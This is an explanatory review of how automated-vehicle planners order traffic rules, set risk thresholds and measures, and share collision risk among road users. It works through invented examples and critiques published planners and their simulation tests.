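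The rule against crossing the centre line removes Wide before the lower-ranked risk rule applies, so adding a threshold to the risk rule can't bring Wide back. Engineers who want the vehicle to choose Wide have to move the centre-line rule below delay or rewrite it to permit crossing when the road ahead is clear.

The last three rows of the table also reproduce the complete rankings of the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority, in that order. A rulebook can therefore match each stakeholder's ranking, though not necessarily for the stakeholder's reasons, since the cyclist doesn't care about the passenger's delay. But this doesn't help decide whose rulebook the car should use. One proposal for avoiding that choice is to give each stakeholder a separate threshold.

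If engineers leave risk and delay unranked, all three trajectories are optimal. Ranking risk first selects Follow, and ranking delay first selects Close. Neither ranking selects Wide, but merging the two rules into one that counts only the worse score would. Every way of completing the order is consistent with the original, but the choice among them determines which trajectory the vehicle takes, so it is more than a technical step.

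### Risk measures and thresholds

On a real road, the planner doesn't know how badly a manoeuvre will violate each rule, because that depends on what other people do. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives every rule its own risk measure and threshold. Let $r_i^{\pi}$ be the uncertain violation of rule $i$ when the car follows policy $\pi$, which in the driving test below is simply a planned trajectory. The risk measure $\rho_i$ turns the possible violations and their probabilities into one number, and $\gamma_i$ is the largest acceptable value of that number. The excess risk is whatever lies above the threshold:

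$$q_i(\pi)=\rho_i(r_i^{\pi}),\qquad e_i(\pi)=\max\{q_i(\pi)-\gamma_i,\,0\}.$$

The rulebook then compares excess risks in the way it would otherwise compare violations.

The choice of risk measure can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a planner simulates 200 possible futures of a merge and records how hard the driver behind has to brake. In 180 of them the driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared, in ten at 3 and in ten at 5. (These numbers are invented.)

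| Risk measure | Value for this merge |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.3 |
| Value at risk, the level exceeded in at most 10% of futures | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 10% | 4 |
| Worst case | 5 |

With a threshold of 2.75, the merge passes on the expected value and on value at risk, and fails on the other two measures. Value at risk ignores how bad the worst 10% are, and would still be 1 if those twenty drivers had to brake at 8. Conditional value at risk would rise to 8. It also depends less on a single freak simulation than the worst case does. For $M$ equally likely futures with violations $r_1,\dots,r_M$ and a tail share $\beta$, it is

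$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\beta M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max(r_j-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial cut-off for where the tail begins. In the example $\beta M$ is 20, and a cut-off of 1 gives the minimum, $1+(10\times 2+10\times 4)/20=4$.

Once the order is complete, the planner works down the rules. If any remaining policies meet a rule's risk threshold, it keeps all of them and removes the rest. It minimises risk only when none meet the threshold, by keeping the policies that exceed it by the least.

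Finding these policies is hard because no formula connects the shape of a trajectory to its simulated risk. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm divides the space of possible trajectories into boxes and evaluates the trajectory at the centre of each. It assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change between trajectories, so the risk at the centre gives a lowest and highest possible risk for the whole box. It discards every box whose lowest possible excess is above the best excess found so far, then halves the widest box left and repeats. If time runs out, it returns the best trajectory found, with a bound on how much better the optimum could be at each level.

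### A test on a highway merge

The algorithm's driving test is a lane change at 15 metres per second, into a gap between one car 45 metres ahead and another 35 metres behind. The driver behind reacts promptly in 45% of simulated futures, late in 25%, weakly in 20% and not at all in 10%. The test runs every candidate trajectory through the same 200 futures.

| Priority | Rule | Tail averaged | Threshold |
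|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not overlap either car | Worst 5% | 0.015 m of overlap |
| 2 | Do not make the driver behind brake | Worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² |
| 3 | Keep three seconds' headway, in front and behind | Worst 10% | 2 s too little |
| 4 | Accelerate, brake and turn gently | None, since only the car's own movement matters | 0 |

The algorithm began with a smooth trajectory calculated without accounting for the other cars. This trajectory met the collision and headway thresholds but exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 metres per second squared and the comfort threshold by 0.6. Within 0.66 milliseconds, the algorithm found a trajectory that also met the braking threshold. It then collected 37 candidates at that level, and ten remained after the headway level. The best trajectory it examined for comfort exceeded that threshold by 0.40 and was found within 22 of the 50 milliseconds allowed.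 A whole run took about 370 risk evaluations.

These times leave out the risk evaluations, each of which requires simulating the drivers' behaviour. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice. The stated bounds don't yet allow for the errors such a network would introduce, or for the error in estimating risk from only 200 futures. The limit on how fast risk can change was also estimated from sampled trajectories in this test. The test therefore shows that working down the levels can be quick once the risks are known, but it is weaker evidence that a car could both evaluate the risks and work down the levels in 50 milliseconds.

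The thresholds are also looser than the names of the rules suggest. The worst 5% of 200 futures is ten futures. If the cars overlap by 15 centimetres in one of the ten and don't touch in the others, the average overlap is 1.5 centimetres and the trajectory satisfies the collision rule. The planner then gains nothing by removing that one-in-200 crash. A trajectory can also satisfy the three-second headway rule when headway averages only one second in the worst tenth of futures. Wongpiromsarn chose these values for a demonstration, and nobody has proposed them for public roads, but they show how much the safety standard can depend on the thresholds, which a regulator couldn't learn from the order of the rules alone.

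Merging equally ranked rules can also distort the choice of trajectory. The test combines front and rear headway by taking the larger violation. Two trajectories that crowd the car behind equally badly can then tie, even if one leaves more room in front, and comfort breaks the tie. The original rulebook would have ranked the one with more room in front higher, however uncomfortable it was.

### What happens when planners compute the order

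The usual way to follow a priority order exactly is to solve one optimisation problem per rule, starting with the top rule, and to require each later solution to do as well on the earlier rules. This method is slow. It also optimises for the top rule without considering the others, so it may reach a solution from which it can't improve on them.

In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues show how this can happen, using two invented rules on a square. The top rule is satisfied anywhere along the bottom of two parallel valleys, and the lower rule favours a point in one of them. A method that concentrates on the top rule descends into the nearest valley. If that is the wrong valley, the method would have to temporarily violate the top rule to cross the ridge into the other.

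Their remedy is a weighted sum whose weights change during the calculation. All the rules start with comparable weights, and the weights of lower-priority rules gradually shrink relative to those of higher-priority ones. In the limit, the sum reproduces the strict order, which no single fixed function can do in general (Debreu's theorem). Slower changes led to the best point more often. From 10,000 random starting points, weights that changed exponentially reached it 2.5% of the time, a slower schedule 73.5% of the time, and the slowest every time.

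Penlington and colleagues then compared their method with the rule-by-rule one on 150 scenarios from recorded traffic data published by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. The two methods tied in 117 scenarios, so the choice of method hardly mattered for most ordinary driving. The rule-by-rule method had worse average violations on all five rules, but only because of a few scenarios, including two in which it left the road and stopped.

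A harder test, run in 15 variants, had a traffic jam in the car's lane and a vehicle cutting in ahead. The rulebook ranked arriving on time above keeping to the lane, so the better choice was to move into the free lane on the left. The new method did so in 14 variants and had the preferable result in 13, while the rule-by-rule method stayed behind the jam in all 15. But the new method briefly broke the speed limit in one variant and ended up on the shoulder in another, and its average violation of the collision rule was higher (0.0038 against 0.00006). Someone who applied the rulebook to these averages would choose the rule-by-rule method.

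These results are harder to read as support for strict priorities because the planner stops after 480 steps. At that point, the published formula gives each rule only about 2.2 times the weight of the next, and the collision rule about 22 times the weight of lane-keeping. The order is strict only in the limit, so the car drives on a weighted sum that still allows trade-offs between priority levels.

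Halder and colleagues turn ranked rules into a single number by sorting violations into levels. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". Each statement comes with a measure of how far a trajectory is from satisfying it. The standard measures record either the size of a violation or its duration, so a car that drifts a metre out of its lane and comes straight back may score the same as one that drifts a metre and stays there. They combine size and duration so that the planner can distinguish the two cases.

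They compared their method with the rule-by-rule one on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and twelve rules. Their method took 0.38 seconds on average, and the rule-by-rule method took 4.9. The rule-by-rule method also found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, although its solutions were of nearly the same quality when it succeeded. That failure rate is partly due to the set-up, because both methods generated candidates at random and the rule-by-rule method rejected any that didn't exactly match the levels already achieved on the higher rules. A different solver might have failed less often. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for a planner that has to update ten times a second.

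The Torc Robotics team whose calculated weights repeatedly became invalid as the truck drove has also built a faster controller, by giving up exact priority. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. At each moment of the plan, every tier has one slack variable, a number measuring how far the car breaks the worst-violated rule in that tier. The controller squares the slacks and penalises them with weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. It produced plans in a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104.

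The controller can still break a safety rule for a large enough gain on lower-ranked rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their penalties bias it towards the priorities without enforcing them. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint so that the solver can always return a plan, even when every available manoeuvre breaks a rule.

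The controller was tested on 150 Waymo scenarios and compared with a replay of what the recorded human driver had done. Averaged over 16 safety and regulatory rules, compliance differed by only 0.04 percentage points. But the controller's compliance with the rules on drivable surfaces, surfaces the car must not enter and speed limits was between 2.1 and 2.9 points lower than the human's, mostly in scenarios where it took a very different path. Its clearest advantage over an ordinary weighted sum may be that it logs which rules the car broke in every cycle and by how much, so an engineer can check this later.

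### Small differences at the top

The oldest complaint about strict priority is that a trivial gain on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Thresholds and levels are the standard answer, and they work in the cyclist example.

Thresholds also create abrupt cutoffs. With a threshold of 7, a manoeuvre with a risk of 7.01 loses to any acceptable alternative, however slow, while one with a risk of 6.99 is treated as being as good as one with no risk. A planner will therefore accept risk right up to the threshold whenever doing so improves the result on a lower-ranked rule. If a variant of Wide had a risk of 7 and a delay of 5.9, the planner would choose it, and the cyclist and oncoming drivers would bear extra risk to save the passenger almost no time. Listing risk again as a last rule with no threshold wouldn't help, since that rule would only break exact ties in delay.

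Levels have a similar drawback. In a test problem with eight rules and five levels of violation each, Halder and colleagues found that the planner broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Using more levels reduced such errors across 10,000 random problems, but it also brings back some of the sensitivity to small differences, so engineers must decide how large a difference should count. Ideally, they would set the levels where the harm changes, for instance at the speed above which a collision is likely to be fatal.

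Thresholds do not help when every option exceeds them. The planner then minimises the excess, and a difference of 0.001 on the top rule again decides which option it chooses. This will happen most often in emergencies, when risk estimates are also least reliable. Ignoring small differences in excess risk would be sensible, but "no worse by more than 0.1" is not transitive. A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C, so a planner that compares options this way may have no consistent best choice. Grouping excess risk into fixed levels avoids that problem, but it treats two nearly equal risks differently when they fall on either side of a boundary.

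### When caution stops the car

With a threshold above zero, a planner that puts crash risk first can set off only when the estimated risk is low enough, so a car that can't see well or can't predict the traffic may still stop. Waiting behind a parked van on a quiet street does little harm, but stopping in a fast lane puts the passengers and the drivers behind at risk of a serious collision. A rulebook can deal with this if its top rule covers the danger that stopping creates. A rule that counts only collisions the car itself drives into will favour stopping too often.

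The cars that stopped in the tests above mostly did so because of calculation failures. The rule-by-rule planner that left the road and stopped had settled on a poor solution at the lane level, which the later rules couldn't repair. The car that stayed behind the traffic jam also made the worse choice under its own rulebook. Better solvers may remove these failures without changing the priorities.

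Halder and colleagues would use their planner only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a trajectory that satisfies all the rules, and an attempt to repair its plan has also failed. Since the resulting manoeuvre deliberately breaks a rule, they suggest that a remote safety operator or an automatic checker should approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This is reasonable for getting past a broken-down vehicle, when the car has time to wait, but it is hard to see how a human could approve a swerve in half a second.

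### Who sets the order

Published planners rank even seemingly uncontroversial priorities differently. Wongpiromsarn ranks headway above comfort, while Hajieghrary and colleagues put headway in the lowest tier, below comfort. Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in lane in their example of the broken-down vehicle, but their list of twelve rules puts staying in lane sixth, preserving the flow of traffic tenth and keeping to the schedule last. A car that followed this list strictly would wait behind the vehicle. It would still leave its lane for an ambulance, because making way for an ambulance ranks third.

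These teams chose their orders to demonstrate their methods, and none claims to have found the right order for public roads. Twelve rules can be ranked in 479,001,600 ways, so deciding that avoiding collisions comes first settles only a small part of the ranking. Wongpiromsarn suggests that future systems could learn the rules, thresholds and priorities from expert demonstrations or from observed safety outcomes. Learning from demonstrations risks copying human drivers' unfair habits, while learning from outcomes still requires someone to decide which outcomes are worse.

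The best reply is that people can at least debate a ranking. A city council can discuss whether keeping buses on schedule should rank above keeping cars in their lane, but it would get nowhere debating whether a weight should be 0.49 or 0.51. This advantage doesn't extend to the thresholds, levels and risk measures, which are numbers, much as weights are. The merging test suggests that they can affect the outcome as much as the ranking does. A published rulebook would have to include them to give a regulator a clear account of what the designers intended.

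Giving one hazard too much priority over another may already have caused automated vehicles to drive unsafely. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over their behaviour around freeway construction zones. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo lists "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one possible cause.

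That phrase is weak evidence for or against ranked rules, because it describes a possible cause and doesn't imply that Waymo's software contains a rulebook. A weighted sum with too little weight on construction zones could behave the same way, as could a neural network trained on too few examples of them, or a planner with sound priorities that overestimated the other hazard. But the case points to a conflict that a short list of priorities would not resolve. Entering a construction zone and hitting another hazard are both safety risks, so a rule that puts safety above comfort and progress doesn't determine which to avoid. Engineers could rank hazards within the safety tier, but a fixed ranking would sometimes send the car into a serious danger to escape a slight one. To prevent that, they need to compare how likely and how severe the two harms are, which is the kind of trade-off that weights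 express.

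## How should a planner share risk among road users?

Two trajectories can be equally safe overall and still endanger different people, as when a car gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to an oncoming driver. So a rule that puts safety first doesn't determine who should bear the risk. To share risk deliberately, a planner needs an estimate of each person's risk on each trajectory and a principle for comparing the estimates.

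### Estimating one person's risk

The usual definition multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do:

$$R_i(u)=p_i(u)\,H_i(u)$$

Here $u$ is a trajectory, $i$ is a road user, and harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner on this definition in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and released its code. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and later researchers have reused its formulas.

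To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The more of that spread the car would cover, the higher the probability. The calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as inaccurate camera data on where a pedestrian is standing.

The harm estimate starts from $\Delta v$, the sudden change in a road user's speed on impact. When A collides with B, the change for A is

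$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle at which they meet. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg. Her speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. A logistic curve then turns the change in speed into harm:

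$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues measured harm as the probability of a serious injury and fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so a crash certain to kill someone and one certain to cause a serious but survivable injury can both score close to 1.

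Risk varies along a trajectory. The planner keeps the highest value for each person, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

### Five principles, four trajectories

Suppose a scooter rider runs a red light in front of an automated car that has a green light, while a cyclist rides beside the car. The planner has found four trajectories. The car can brake in a straight line (Straight), brake while edging towards the cyclist (Towards) or away from her (Away), or brake late and swerve (Swerve). The risks below are invented and are given in thousandths.

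| Trajectory | Passenger | Scooter rider | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Towards | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Away | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Swerve | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each of four principles assigns a penalty to every trajectory, and each leads to a different choice of trajectory. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of road users and $r_i$ is person $i$'s responsibility for the danger, here 0.5 for the scooter rider and 0 for the others.

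| Principle | Cost to minimise | Straight | Towards | Away | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Least inequality | $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$ | 5.3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Least risk for the worst-off | $\max_i R_i$ | 9 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Less protection for whoever created the danger | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(1-r_i)R_i$ | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

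The least-total principle selects Straight, which leaves three quarters of the risk with one person. Equality selects Swerve, which is hard to defend because all three people would be safer on Towards. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A principle based only on the gaps between people can favour making everyone worse off. Putting the worst-off first avoids that mistake and selects Towards. Compared with Straight, this lowers the scooter rider's risk by three units but raises the combined risk to the passenger and the cyclist by five.

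The responsibility principle selects Away, which raises the scooter rider's risk from 9 to 12 in order to remove the cyclist's. That may seem fair if the rider was showing off, but much less fair if he is twelve years old. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by contrasting a pedestrian who steps out carelessly with one who is running for his life. A car's sensors are unlikely to tell the two apart. The software can, however, calculate where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule, and assign them responsibility for a collision outside that area. The planner also assigns drivers of motor vehicles a small responsibility that grows with the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research how much responsibility a given offence should carry.

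A ceiling on anyone's risk works as a constraint, $R_i\le R_{\max}$. A ceiling of 8 rules out Straight and Away, so the least-total principle selects Towards. If the ceiling is raised to 10, the principle selects Straight again. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their ceiling with a car that stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would be too risky. If every trajectory breaks the ceiling, their planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone.

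Such a ceiling limits the risk of a single manoeuvre, but people accumulate risk over many. Suppose it allowed a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per overtake. If automated cars overtook a commuting cyclist 100 times a day on 250 days a year, her chance of serious injury would be about 2.5% a year, even though every car stayed within the ceiling.

### The combined formula and its first test

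Since no single principle seems acceptable alone, Geisslinger and colleagues add four of them together and keep the ceiling as a separate check:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, and $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$ is the discount for responsibility. It shares the weight $w_B$ so that the planner never gains by raising a responsible person's risk for no benefit to anyone else. In the preprint's printed formulas, however, $J_B$ is divided by the number of road users, $n$, but $J_R$ is not. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5 for the scooter rider, each unit of his risk would add a third to $J_B$ and a half to the discount, so the planner would gain by endangering him. Dividing both sums by $n$, as in the table above, removes the problem.

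$J_M$ is the term for the worst-off, but it looks at harm and ignores probability:

$$J_M=\left[\max_i H_i\right]^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

A planner that used only this term would choose a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 0.3 over a one-in-100,000 chance of a harm of 0.9, although the first risk is over 3,000 times larger. The exponent $\gamma$ reduces the term's influence, so it works much like another weight. For example, a collision with a probability of one in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5 has a risk of 0.0005. For that collision, $J_M$ is 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 0.001 when $\gamma$ is 10.

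Combining principles therefore brings back the problem of choosing weights. In the scooter example, a planner that minimises only the average risk plus $w$ times the inequality selects Straight when $w$ is below 0.2, Towards when $w$ is between 0.2 and about 1.17, and Swerve when $w$ is higher. Swerve is worse for everybody than Towards, so a moderately strong preference for equality is enough to cause levelling down. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose final weights, which they think should come from a social consensus.

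For their test, they gave all the principles equal weights and ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared the "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero with all three planners, they looked at the 100 highest in each group of road users.

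The selfish and ethical planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was slightly higher with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, but the risk to other road users was clearly lower. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. The paper shows these changes in charts and gives no percentages. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car because collisions injure them more severely.

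When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from collisions that occurred in the simulations, however, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the car. They attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The test supports the claim that the formula shifts estimated risk in the intended direction, but provides little evidence about whether fewer people would get hurt.

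### "Ethical" and "selfish" costs in a learning system

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies the same formulas in reinforcement learning. Its software, EthicAR, learns to earn reward for speed, progress and smooth driving while keeping a separate risk score below a limit. The ethical version of this score combines average risk, inequality and worst harm, while the selfish version counts only the average risk to the car itself. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 75 others.

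| Cost limit | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to the car, selfish | Risk to the car, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The ethical cost lowered the risk to others at all three limits and made the car itself safer at two of them. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the passenger. This is plausible, because both parties' risks depend on the same collision probability, so a car that avoids hitting other people also avoids being hit. But the risks varied widely across scenarios. At the strictest limit, the risk to others was 0.071 with a spread of 0.074 for the ethical version, and 0.099 with a spread of 0.070 for the selfish one.

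The simplified versions that Li and Okhrin trained for comparison weaken the case further. In seven comparisons between the selfish and ethical costs, the ethical cost gave others a lower risk in only two. In one version, which subtracted the cost from the reward, the risk to others was 0.398 with no risk cost, 0.164 with the selfish cost and 0.158 with the ethical cost. Penalising collision risk accounted for nearly all of that reduction, and taking account of who would be hurt added little. Li and Okhrin attribute the simpler versions' poor results to ineffective training, which may be right, but it means that the formula alone doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

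The way the software estimates probability also matters for ordinary driving. If two road users wouldn't overlap when both follow their expected paths, it sets the probability of a collision to zero. A car could therefore pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare and the software would count no collision risk, as long as it predicted that she would ride straight on. For pedestrians and cyclists, the "prediction" is the path they actually took in the recording plus some random error, and a car on a real road couldn't know that path in advance.

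Even so, EthicAR kept its distance behind a cyclist throughout a recorded scene much like the running example, with dense oncoming traffic. The version without a risk cost tried to squeeze past. Li and Okhrin present EthicAR's behavior as socially acceptable, but this is one of four scenes they selected. The cyclist in the running example would only partly agree with them, since her first choice is Wide.

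### Planning from the other person's position

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that existing planners estimate everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is coming and is very uncertain about how it will move.

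One criticism of the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is that it misses differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well road users can predict each other. The criticism seems mistaken about harm, because the $\Delta v$ formula assigns more harm to the lighter party, but it is correct about prediction.

Their own planner uses two risks for each pair. $R^{e\leftarrow o}$ is the risk that road user $o$ poses to the automated car (the "ego" vehicle, $e$), given what the car knows. $R^{o\leftarrow e}$ is the risk that the car poses to $o$, given what $o$ could know about the car. With $N$ other road users, a weight $w$ and a factor $\gamma_t$ that discounts later moments, the planner can minimise any of three costs:

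$$J_{\text{egoistic}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{o}\gamma_tR_t^{e\leftarrow o},\qquad J_{\text{altruistic}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{o}\gamma_tR_t^{o\leftarrow e},$$

$$J_{\text{collective}}=\tfrac12\left(J_{\text{egoistic}}+J_{\text{altruistic}}\right)$$

The collective cost also applies the least-total principle, but with a different method of estimating each risk. It has no term for equality or for the worst-off.

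Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 were on a highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, assuming that other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

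The altruistic cost, which ignores the car's own risk, had the worst total. It put the car in considerably more danger without consistently protecting others better than the collective cost. It also slowed the car, which covered between 46 and 51 metres on average at T-junctions, against 52 with either of the other costs.

The collective cost didn't always make the car drive more cautiously. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, but dropped back and took a larger gap behind the next vehicle when they couldn't. The cyclist in the running example can't see what is behind her, so she has little idea when a car will pull out to pass. A planner of this type would leave her more room because of this uncertainty.

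These percentages depend on uncertainty levels that Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand, because models of how other people predict what an automated car will do barely exist. The other vehicles again didn't react, and T-junctions made up 80% of the scenarios. The risk calculated from another driver's position reflects what she could work out from what she can see, which may differ from her actual chance of being hit. A reduction could therefore mean fewer surprises more than fewer injuries. Surprised drivers do sometimes swerve, so surprises and injuries are connected, but the simulation can't show how closely.

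### Claims of different strength

Apart from the discount for responsibility, these formulas count a given risk the same whoever bears it. Ethical Valence Theory drops that assumption. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suppose that every road user has a moral claim on how the vehicle behaves, which is stronger the more harm the person would suffer. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much importance the public attaches to protecting that type of person. A moral profile is the rule that combines claims and valences into a decision.

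Evans and colleagues offer an illustrative ranking, based on survey results, that puts pedestrians under 18 first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. A 40-year-old pedestrian therefore ranks below a 70-year-old passenger, even though the car's body protects the passenger. Evans and colleagues accept that official ethics codes may forbid any ranking by age, which would leave only circumstances, such as being on a bicycle, as a basis for ranking.

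Two proposed profiles cover crashes that the car can't avoid. "Risk-averse altruism" minimises the expected harm to the person with the highest valence, unless the danger to the car's passengers is severe. "Threshold egoism" minimises the passengers' expected harm, unless the danger to someone with a higher valence is severe. Danger counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a limit, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 metres per second in a frontal collision between vehicles.

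In their worked example the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 15 metres per second, every option is severe, so each profile uses its exception, and the "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian to protect its passengers. At half that speed, hitting the wall or the pedestrian is no longer severe, and each profile follows its main rule. At some point between the two speeds, a slight increase changes who gets hit. A buyer or regulator who knew only the profile's name would probably expect the opposite of what the car does at the higher speed.

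*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends valences to ordinary driving. The planner multiplies the penalty for approaching each road user by a weight that depends on the person's valence, so the car slows down or leaves more room for people with stronger claims. The chapter nevertheless describes normal driving as allowing the car to satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. That may be true of injuries on most trips, but it isn't true of risk, because a car that moves over for a cyclist shifts some risk to others.

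The chapter also offers three rules for unavoidable collisions, where $h_i(a)$ is the expected harm to person $i$ from action $a$ and $w_i$ is the weight for that person's valence:

- The contractarian rule minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code and may not endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving onto the pavement.
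- The utilitarian rule minimises $\sum_i w_ih_i(a)$.
- The egalitarian rule minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{var}_i(a)\,h_i(a)$, where the variance is a measure of how unequally an action distributes harm.

The egalitarian rule has the same weakness as Swerve. If the variance measures how far each person's harm is from the average, an action that injures everyone equally badly has zero variance, so the rule prefers it to one that slightly injures a single person. The utilitarian rule fits poorly with the original theory, which compares individuals' claims one at a time and doesn't allow many small claims to add up against a large one. Evans and colleagues suggest setting the weights by choosing standard cases with agreed answers and searching for values that reproduce those answers. The theory then gives the agreed answers in those cases by construction, so its value depends on whether people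 also accept its answers in other cases.

### Age, body weight and missed pedestrians

Even a planner without valences may treat people differently through its harm estimates. Age is the clearest case, because the same collision is more likely to seriously injure an older person. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude both age and gender on principle, so their planner will tend to underestimate the harm to an 80-year-old pedestrian and give her less room than her actual risk justifies. Including age would correct that, but a planner that minimises total harm would sometimes steer towards the younger of two people because he is more likely to recover.

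Evans and colleagues discuss a similar case from Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, which penalises him for being careful and gives other riders a reason not to wear one. Hitting the other rider instead looks like punishing him for not wearing a helmet.

The $\Delta v$ formula includes body weight, but this makes little difference for pedestrians. In a collision with a 1,500 kg car, the speed of a 50 kg pedestrian changes only about 3% more than that of a 100 kg pedestrian. Vehicle weight matters far more. When a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide, the lighter one undergoes 71% of the total change in speed, so a planner using the formula will be more careful around small cars. The limits that Evans and colleagues use for collisions between vehicles come from crash data on belted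 front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, and may be wrong for a child in the back.

All of these formulas add up or compare risks only for the people the software has detected. When it misses someone, her risk is left out of the total, the inequality and the maximum, and changing the weights cannot correct this. Late detection is nearly as serious. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the software detects her at once, the car stops after about 7 metres. If detection takes half a second longer, the car hits her at about 5.5 metres per second. A detector that was slower to find children, or people with dark skin at night, would expose them to more danger even if the planner weighed everyone's risk equally.

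None of the three papers tests whether the car detects some groups of people less reliably than others. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that bias in a risk model would carry over into the car's decisions, but they model only the uncertainty in predicted movements. Li and Okhrin assume reliable perception. Tolksdorf and colleagues vary how well other people can predict the car, but not how well the car detects them. To check for such gaps, engineers would have to compare missed and late detections between groups at the same distance and in the same light. They would need test images labelled by age and skin tone, which the planner itself shouldn't use to rank people. If they found a gap, they would have to improve the detector, or make the car slow down in places such as school streets even when it hasn't detected a child, because changing the risk formula wouldn't close the gap.

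## How are stakeholders' values turned into design requirements?

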